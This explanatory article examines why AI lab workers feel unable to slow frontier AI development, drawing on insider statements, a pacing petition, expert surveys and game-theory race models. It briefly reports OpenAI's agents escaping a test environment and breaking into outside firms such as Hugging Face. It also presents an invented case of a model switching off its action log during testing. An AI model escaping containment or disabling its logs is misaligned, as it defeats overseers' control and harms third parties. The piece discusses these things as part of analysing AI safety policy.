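# The "runaway train" problem: why people who build AI feel unable to slow it down

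## What does it mean to say that AI workers cannot brake?

Many people who build or use advanced artificial intelligence think it is advancing too fast for anyone to keep it safe. Many of them also think they cannot slow it down, because a competitor would carry on without them. The "runaway train" is a popular image for this view. It best describes the mood at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A version of this view also exists among deployers, organisations that use AI systems made by others in their own work or products, such as a bank that answers its customers with a chatbot or a hospital that drafts letters with one.

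By late November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the models they had built, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen people who knew the internal debates. Some insiders expected researchers to find a way to control these models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Mills does not name her sources, so it is hard to say what share of the staff agrees with them.

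Jacob Coxon, who resigned with a long public post, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes the question that he said in September people commonly ask: "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" One frequent answer is that nobody in particular can brake. Whether that is true depends on who is speaking and what they want to slow.

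### The train and its brakes

The description of AI development as a runaway train predates the alarms of 2026. On 5 June 2024 Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024) wrote of "the runaway train of AI development" and predicted that a new open letter from current and former OpenAI employees would do nothing to slow it. The employees were asking for whistleblower protections, which is a narrower request than a slowdown. Axios noted that prominent researchers and technology leaders had asked for a six-month pause in advanced AI development in March 2023, and no pause followed. Investors and technology companies had since committed tens of billions of dollars to going faster. Axios added that nobody had managed to halt the earlier investment waves behind personal computers, the internet and smartphones.

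The Hustle, a business newsletter, took up the argument and declared in a headline that the brakes "have already been cut". In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told a panel of American and Chinese computer scientists that the world's richest and most powerful people were building "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). By that summer the wording had shifted. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the brake exists, but no single lab can risk pulling it alone.

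A lab that is unable to brake differs from one that would lose too much by braking alone. In the second case, several labs might manage to brake together, or one might accept the loss. Members of the same American administration have disagreed about whether labs can stop. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We can't pause", because China would not. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He thought the companies already had all the power they needed to do so.

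A train is also a poor model in that it has a single driver and a single set of brakes, while AI development has many companies, each with its own controls. An essay in Time (2023) instead described a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. The essay treats the danger as real, but people in that position need not be helpless, because they can talk, make promises, check that others keep them and ask governments to set rules.

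Both pictures describe a *race dynamic*, in which each competitor speeds up or takes more risk because it expects the others to. Google is the usual example. It had long led the world in AI research and was moving fairly cautiously until OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Axios reported that Google's leaders and investors then felt they had no choice but to hurry, and The Hustle pointed out that this would make OpenAI hurry too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, described the same loop in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted. He wrote that even if a lab truly wants to be responsible, others can "cut corners to catch up", and so everyone accelerates.

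Competitors face a *collective action problem* when they would all be better off holding back together but each has reason not to. One commonly discussed remedy is a *unilateral slowdown*, in which one person, company or country slows down with no promise that others will. Another is *pacing*, which means deliberately setting the speed of frontier AI development across several companies or countries. More than 1,200 AI company employees requested pacing in a July 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier".

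### Who the workers are and what they control

"AI worker" covers people with very different powers. Job titles and procedures vary from company to company, but the division of decisions is broadly this:

| Worker | Usually decides | Usually leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who raises capability | Which experiments to run, which training methods to propose | The computing budget, the release date |
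| Safety or evaluation staff | What to test, how to describe the result, which fix to recommend | Whether a bad result delays the launch |
| Product engineer | Features, usage limits, default settings | Which model the company trains next |
| Manager or executive | Staffing, schedule, whether to train or release | What rival companies do |
| Staff of a deployer | Where to use the system, which human checks to keep | How the lab built the model |

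Safety staff are in the most awkward position, because they look for reasons for caution but somebody else must act on them. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until he resigned in February 2026. The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost* describes a project in which he searched 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude model for answers that might distort users' perceptions or reinforce harmful beliefs. Severe risks appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users often gave the riskier exchanges higher approval. A researcher can establish this, but how the company handles risky answers that its customers like is a product decision.

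Such teams can also lose standing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a cycle in which executives give a safety team priority, lose enthusiasm as commercial pressure grows, cut its funding, and finally dissolve it with a statement that its work is now everyone's responsibility. This is one journalist's generalisation, drawn partly from Meta and from Google's AI ethics team, and it does not show how often the cycle occurs. But it explains why a person might have some influence over a launch one year and very little the next.

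Companies that deploy AI are further from the frontier than the labs and can often slow down more easily. An Axios newsletter from about May 2025 described chief executives who were betting on AI to replace staff because they too believed they were in a race. Some had already backtracked. A company that has bought an AI system can use it less, or stop, without asking a lab's permission. One customer's decision will hardly affect OpenAI, but the labs need many customers to justify what they have spent.

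### Three claims that sound alike

When someone in this industry says "I can't stop it", they may mean any of these:

- **"I cannot slow the field."** Whatever I do, the frontier labs taken together will advance at about the same speed.
- **"I cannot slow my company."** Whatever I do, my employer will train and release its models on about the same dates.
- **"I cannot decline my own part."** I have no real option of refusing this task, moving to other work or leaving.

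People easily move from one claim to another, usually from a claim about the field to one about themselves. They reason that the race will go on, so they may as well finish this training run. This is a mistake, because each claim can be true while the others are false.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios. He could evidently slow his company, and nothing suggests that he was unable to give up his own part in the work. But a pause at OpenAI gave him no control over the training schedule at Google or Anthropic. Of the three claims, he could make only "I cannot slow the field", and even that is less clear in his case because he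 can call the White House.

Coxon's position was nearly the reverse. He had no authority over Anthropic's schedule, but he could refuse to do his own part, and did. His effect on the field is harder to judge. The Week reported that one of his posts had over 172 million views, and within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry-wide slowdown and House Democrats were demanding that Congress stay in session to pass AI rules. Coxon may have caused little of this, and calls for a slowdown don't guarantee one. Still, his case shows how someone could be right that they cannot slow their company but wrong that they cannot slow the field, since a researcher who fails to persuade a single manager might still help bring about a law that binds every lab.

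It is rarer for a worker to be unable to stop her own work but able to slow the industry. An engineer whose right to live in the country depends on her job may be unable to refuse an assignment or resign. But if she is assigned to test a model, an honest report could delay its release, and a long enough delay at the leading company might ease the pressure on its competitors.

In talk of the AI race, "cannot" generally means that the speaker is unwilling to lose market share, money, career or national advantage, and seldom that an action is impossible. Vance's retort is a good answer to a company that says it is literally unable to stop, but a weaker one to a company that says stopping would hand the lead to someone worse, because that prediction about its rivals might be correct.

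### Feeling stuck and being stuck

AI workers can be wrong about whether they have the power to slow their company down. OpenAI's staff, for example, had enough power in late 2023 to reverse a decision by their own board. After the board dismissed Altman, virtually every employee signed a letter demanding his return, and he returned. Axios conceded that this open letter, unlike those about safety, "did get results". But the employees used their leverage to restore a chief executive, and as many might not have united behind a delay.

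People can also overestimate their power to brake. Members of a well-funded safety team may wrongly believe that they could stop a dangerous release, and find out only when they first try.

Statements from employees and company spokespeople do not settle which error is more common. The employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson pointed to delays in the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. PBS had earlier quoted Anthropic's pledge to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The delay is better evidence than the pledge because it has already happened, though a pause to improve security is much less than some employees want. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing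 concern over existential risks of AI*, notes that people have often dismissed the industry's dire predictions as marketing, or as a bid for regulation that would favour the leading companies. Even if the speakers are self-interested, they may still be right about the race.

Not having chosen the race is also different from not being free to leave it. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that they presented as more responsible. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory of the 2023 letter asking for a pause, incorporated an AI company in the same month he signed it. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, mocks this pattern, in which each new lab is founded to stop the last one from winning and then becomes the reason to found the next. Founders like these chose to enter the race, even if they now find it hard to get out. A graduate who joined a lab last year did not start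 the race and may well be able to leave it by resigning.

According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. "Locked in" suggests a trap, but that belief is a judgement about competitors, which people can revise. Alberto offers a caricature of lab employees in which some would rather be doing anything else and others can imagine nothing better. Only the reluctant ones are likely to be troubled by the lack of a brake.

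### An invented case: the tester

In this invented case, a woman works on the evaluation team of a frontier lab. Two weeks before a launch, she finds that the new model switches off the log of its actions in four out of two hundred runs when she gives it a long programming task. The engineers do not know why. A rival is about to release a model of similar ability.

Without anyone's agreement, she can write the finding down accurately, refuse to sign a statement that testing is complete, ask for other work, or resign, though any of these may have bad consequences for her. She cannot prevent a colleague from signing in her place, but her refusal means that whoever signs will have to do so knowing about the four runs.

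Her influence over the launch depends on details that general talk about a race leaves out, such as whether a launch needs her team's approval, whether the company has written down which findings trigger a delay, and whether the head of evaluation can reach the chief executive without going through the manager who owns the launch date. With a firm rule in place, four bad runs might be enough to delay the launch. Without one, she has to persuade people, and the rival's release makes each day of delay harder for them to accept. Even if she can't stop the launch, she may still be able to slow it or limit it. She could ask the lab to release the model without its programming tools, to a few customers first, or a fortnight late.

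A tester who finds a fault in her lab's model has the least influence over the rest of the field. If her lab waits, the rival's model comes out anyway, and the delay may change only who is first. She does not know whether the rival's model has the same fault, but it might, because the two labs train their models in similar ways. The rival may also employ a tester who has seen the same fault and whose managers are telling her that they cannot wait because of their competitor. The two testers would have trouble comparing notes because each owes her employer confidentiality. Their employers would find it hard to pause together, since AI companies fear antitrust trouble if they agree among themselves to do so, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). A regulator or outside evaluator who heard from both testers would know that the two labs have the same reason to stop,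 which neither lab knows.

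## What do people who build AI say about the race?

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival frontier labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They argued that society may need to gain time, but that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for pacing AI development.

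The signatories want to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party to verify any slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

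The statement's claim is weaker than "we cannot stop", and someone could sign it while believing that their own employer should slow down immediately. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many staff see a race dynamic, but not that they feel helpless.

### Who signed, and how many did not

An early version of the site had 1,171 signatures. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the total at 1,224 a day after publication. Many signatories help run their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed along with four of its co-founders. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, as well as the chief scientist of Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Staff of Elon Musk's xAI were notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI wrote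 only that the world may need pacing "at some point in the future".

The sentence about pressure means something different depending on who signs it. Amodei feels pressure from rival companies, while a junior researcher at Anthropic may feel it mainly through her managers.

Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reprinted, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees that each company had on LinkedIn:

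| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

About 96% of these companies' staff had not signed by that evening. Some of them sell software or run the offices and may have no view on automated research. Others may not have heard of the statement, or may have found it too weak. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff, according to thezvi. It is easier to sign a petition when your chief executive has signed it, so the gap in signing rates between Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's staff are three times as worried.

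### From a ban to "a thousand beautiful futures"

Seventy-six signatories had added personal comments to the early version of the site. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, came closest to the runaway train image when he compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". He used "willing" to describe companies that prefer not to stop alone, and he thought they could still agree to slow down together.

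John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish *common knowledge*. People have common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in a race because a researcher who would support a slowdown if others did may keep quiet until she learns that they feel the same way. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

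Other signatories disagreed about what should happen next. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" with superintelligent machines. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder to find.

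The statement's wording made this breadth possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, complained that the drafters had softened the danger with phrases such as "may need". thezvi answered that the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. Both are probably right, so the number of signatures measures support for the mildest version of the claim.

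### What staff say among themselves

Staff were less guarded in private. The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees of the leading companies for an article that The Irish Times republished in September. Nine of them said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July to discuss what to do, and that many had agreed the industry was building AI too fast. When Coxon resigned, a colleague wrote that he "took the group chat public".

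Six of the dozen said that workers were now urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards, which goes well beyond the July statement. The dozen are a small group who were willing to talk to a reporter, and some may belong to the same chat groups, so their accounts can show that executives have heard this demand but not how widespread it is. Sam Altman told an employee meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that by October he was taking staff through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed.

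Several researchers also spoke publicly after Coxon left. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects similar posts. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view is common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the current pace "frankly terrifying".

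Hubinger wrote about danger but did not say whether Anthropic could stop. Someone who shares his estimate could believe either that their company is free to halt tomorrow or that it has no choice. Many of the September posts also discuss danger without addressing this question, so anyone who counts alarmed researchers will overestimate how many have said they cannot slow down.

In *An Alien Mind*, a post of 6 September, Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and warned that AI systems would increasingly drive their own development. He believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards. Gao also works at OpenAI and signed the same statement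 as Pachocki, but thinks nobody is willing to stop alone.

The promise is hard to evaluate because Pachocki did not say what would make a halt necessary. That same weekend, his employer published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its own research, as Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Pachocki's tone had also changed since April, when he told reporters at the launch of GPT-5.5 that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow" and promised much larger improvements, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Perhaps he came to fear the acceleration he had predicted, though a product launch also calls for a different message from an essay on safety.

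### The Palisade interviews

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, filmed 22 interviews with people who work or used to work at the leading labs. It had published twelve of them on frominside.ai when the Czech technology magazine SMARTmania described the series in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

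The interviewees' reasons for staying or leaving are more useful here than their estimates. Neither Nanda nor Jeffrey Ladish said he had no choice. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

Irving, who has worked at two of these labs, rejects the idea that they are unable to slow down. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate the extent to which the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. In a podcast interview introduced by Tom Reed, he estimated that a slowdown would need the agreement of fewer than ten people, including the heads of the labs, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. He added that no lab chief executive wants to hear the argument for acting alone. He may be right about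 who could order a slowdown, but each of these people answers to investors, voters or a party, which makes agreement harder than one might expect among so few people.

Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety team members are over-represented. The interviews can show that experienced insiders hold a view and how they defend it, but the share of interviewees who hold it is weak evidence of how common the view is among people who build AI.

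### Surveys of experts

Surveys also reach people outside the labs. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a *Delphi study* with 272 international experts, published in 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Participants in a Delphi study give anonymous ratings with their reasons, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study had three rounds and covered 24 risks from AI, including "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

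Experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 on average, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). This put it level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition causes a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carry on as they are. A catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. When they assumed that companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk, their estimate dropped to about 7%.

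The experts' estimate for dangerous capabilities fell less steeply, from 21.5% to 12%, than that drop of more than half, so they may regard the race as easier to fix than the technology. But Saeri and colleagues caution that they could not tell whether the experts thought a risk was tractable or assumed that somebody was already working on it, and different experts may have imagined different efforts. Experts also rated the severity only of risks within their own expertise. When everyone on the panel picked their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

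For nearly all the risks, the panel gave developers of general-purpose AI a median score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility, which included their ability to address the problem. Saeri and colleagues nonetheless describe a collective action problem, because a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the cost alone.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed a larger sample in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its 1,489 respondents gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18%, that AI leads to human extinction or permanently and severely weakens humanity, according to SMARTmania. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. This question, like Hubinger's post, was about danger, and respondents who gave the same odds of disaster might want AI to be developed at very different speeds, depending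 on how much benefit they expect from it and whether they think extra time would help.

### People who are not looking for a brake

WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that not everyone in the industry shares the alarm. Some of those who do share it continue because they think it is right. Amodei believes that AI will ultimately help humanity if companies build it carefully enough. Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems, though he also warns that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). The defence argument depends on what other developers do, but someone who accepts it is choosing to go fast for a reason and might not slow down even if she could.

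People who build AI may keep going out of curiosity as much as compulsion. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a biography of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, discussed the book in an interview with the online magazine Persuasion. Mallaby thinks that AI's builders accept a technological risk much as the rest of us do, excited and scared at once. His interviewer pointed to a recurring theme of the book, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that even someone very worried about where discovery leads can't resist the thrill of it. A person in that position may call the race unstoppable when she is actually unable to stop herself from taking part.

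A few people are content for machines to take over. The writer Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed people in Silicon Valley off the record, recalled a man who worried that humans might stay in charge, because he thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more. She told the story in an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi, and added that she did not think the view was common in the labs.

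Investors continue to fund those who want to go faster. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Inherent, a start-up that pursues self-improving AI and raised $50 million earlier in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. Inherent's chief scientist, Edward Hughes, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and said that pacing would give people time to understand how AI changes society. Building a technology while asking for a way to slow it is not contradictory, but Inherent's founders, like Anthropic's, chose to join the race.

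Even Coxon, whose warnings set off the September debate, was optimistic about coordination. WYSO reports that he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable.

### Sincerity and self-interest

Frightening talk about AI may help sell it. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* observes that a company that says its product could end the world is also saying the product is powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind conceded in her Palisade interview that viewers should distrust her because a lab pays her. Drake Thomas of Anthropic responded heatedly to the charge that such talk is marketing, writing that he and his colleagues were simply scared and that he would give up all his shares in the company to raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. Zeteo asked whether they would feel the same once Anthropic's stock market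 listing had brought in billions. The question is fair, since nobody has yet asked Thomas to give up his shares.

Coxon gave a better reply, saying that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. If the fear were advertising, they would do the opposite. The staff chats in the New York Times report support this, because employees who exaggerate to attract customers have little reason to do so in messages to one another. Altman has also delayed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, citing safety. The delay could cost the company a lot, though it may have had other reasons to wait.

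In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow very rich. Her objection would hold even if the executives were sincere, because sincere warnings can still be convenient for them.

Executives gain more from the claim that they cannot slow down alone than from the claim that AI is dangerous. If only governments can stop the race, the public should direct its demands at governments, and the company may keep training models in the meantime. Curi and colleagues report that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, says technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His point suggests testing whether a company wants government to slow the race by checking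 whether its lobbyists support bills that would do so, even bills that would bind that company first.

Self-interest explains less of what former staff say. Steven Adler had already left OpenAI when he wrote in January 2025 that the labs seemed stuck in a "really bad equilibrium", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Pretty terrified by the pace of AI development’*. He had no product to promote and was criticising his old employer. Irving has also left the labs, but he thinks a lab could stop on its own. People who are independent of the labs can evidently still disagree, so it is better to judge each man's account of the incentives than his motives.

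The public record also leaves out people who are afraid to speak. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that researchers had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI say their dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). An engineer who thinks the alarm is overblown may also hesitate to say so when her chief executive has signed a petition and her team is circulating another. A confidential poll of a random sample of lab staff could reach both groups. It would need separate questions about how dangerous they think AI is, how fast they would like it to advance, and whether they believe their own company could slow down alone.

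## Why might no company slow down alone?

Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks no lab is willing to stop alone, while Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there, thinks any lab could. Both may be right, because a company that can stop may still expect to lose by stopping. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that expectation is correct.

### Two labs and four outcomes

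In a simple model, two equally strong labs each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the value of each outcome to one lab, counting money, reputation and safety together. The values are the same for its rival.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If its rival slows, a lab gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better by one point either way, so it is the *dominant* choice. Both labs therefore race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by slowing together. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep silent than if they both betray.

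A lab that is certain its rival will slow down still gains a point by racing, so trust does not help. A regulator could change this by taking 2 points from any lab that races. Racing would then earn 2 against a slow rival and −1 against a racing one, so slowing would be better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 point would work, as long as somebody can detect the racing and enforce the penalty.

The lab's best choice depends on its rival if there is no penalty and the only change is that racing against a slow rival earns 2 instead of 4. This might happen because customers avoid a lab that rushes, or because its managers are afraid of what they would build. Slowing is then better against a slow rival (3 versus 2), but racing is still better against a racing one (1 versus 0), so the lab has to guess what its rival will do. If the rival slows with probability *p*, slowing earns 3*p* on average,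 while racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, so when *p* is at least one half.

This second game is an *assurance game*, in which each player prefers to hold back if confident that the other will too. Other writers call it a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, both labs slowing or both labs racing, because in either case neither lab wants to change course alone.

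In an assurance game, each lab wants to slow down once it knows the other is slowing, so an inspector with no power to punish anyone could give the labs enough reason to trust each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would still gain by cheating after the inspector confirmed that the other was slowing, so the labs need enforcement. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for both verification and rules that bind every company.

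The worse it is to be left behind, the more each lab needs to trust the other before it slows down. If the payoff for slowing alone falls from 0 to −2, the expected payoff from slowing becomes 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*). Both labs still want to slow together, but slowing is now worthwhile only when *p* is at least three quarters.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Each condition matches one of the numbers in these games:

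| Condition | Effect in the game |
|---|---|
| High trust between developers | Raises *p* |
| Shared upside: large gains if all cooperate | Raises the 3 |
| Low exposure: small losses for a company that cooperates alone | Raises the 0 |
| Low advantage: little gain from exploiting a company that cooperates | Lowers the 4 |
| Shared downside: heavy losses if nobody cooperates | Lowers the 1 |

Drug companies gain a lot by being first to market, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers make selling an unsafe drug expensive. In 2019, these pressures were weaker in AI than in older industries.

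### How far ahead must a careful lab be?

In the two games above, a lab either slows or races, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Each team also has a *capability*, its skill at building AI. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.

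The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

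Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ, the enmity *e* and the leader's safety level *s*. The laggard then has two options:

- **Overtake.** It has to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of just under *s* − Δ, and since its own success is worth 1, this is also what it can expect to earn.
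- **Stay behind.** The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the leader's success is worth 1 − *e* to the laggard, so it can expect *s*(1 − *e*).

The laggard stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

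If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the laggard would cut its own precautions almost to nothing and win. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.25, the safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If the enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose total safety without being overtaken.

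Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity towards its rivals, but only the trailing team's enmity affects how many precautions the leader takes. A leader with no ill will towards anyone would still have to cut its precautions if a bitter rival were close behind. Safety-minded people at a leading lab could therefore truthfully say that competition forces them to take fewer precautions, though the model also implies that they would gain by making the rival less hostile.

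Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge tends to make the race more dangerous. The next table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is at its maximum and capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
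| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team gains little by cutting its precautions if it has no idea where it stands, but a leader that sees a rival close behind has a clear reason to cut them. However, when enmity between teams is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

Adding teams to the race usually increases the danger. One of five equal teams has only a one in five chance of winning, so it will seldom bear the consequences of its own corner-cutting. But extra teams reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because in that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

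In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers had almost no information about one another's capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Frontier labs are now closer to having full information, since they sell their models to the public and outsiders publish test scores within days. But labs in an assurance game need to know whether rivals are keeping their promises, rather than how capable those rivals are. An inspector who checked this but also revealed that two labs were nearly tied might make them less careful.

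### Can racing be irrational?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that racing is in a developer's interest at all. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, the TIME essay that pictured a crowd on thin ice, Grace (2023) points out that one side can win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities that each drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. Other cities doing this is a poor reason to want the biggest horse in your own.

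*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how dangerous superintelligence must be for the race to stop being a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a developer who builds superintelligence alone gains *W* if it stays under control and loses *D* if it does not, and the chance of losing control is *q*. If nobody builds it, nothing changes. Building while the rival pauses is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. When *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), this value is negative, so each developer does better to pause if the other pauses, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

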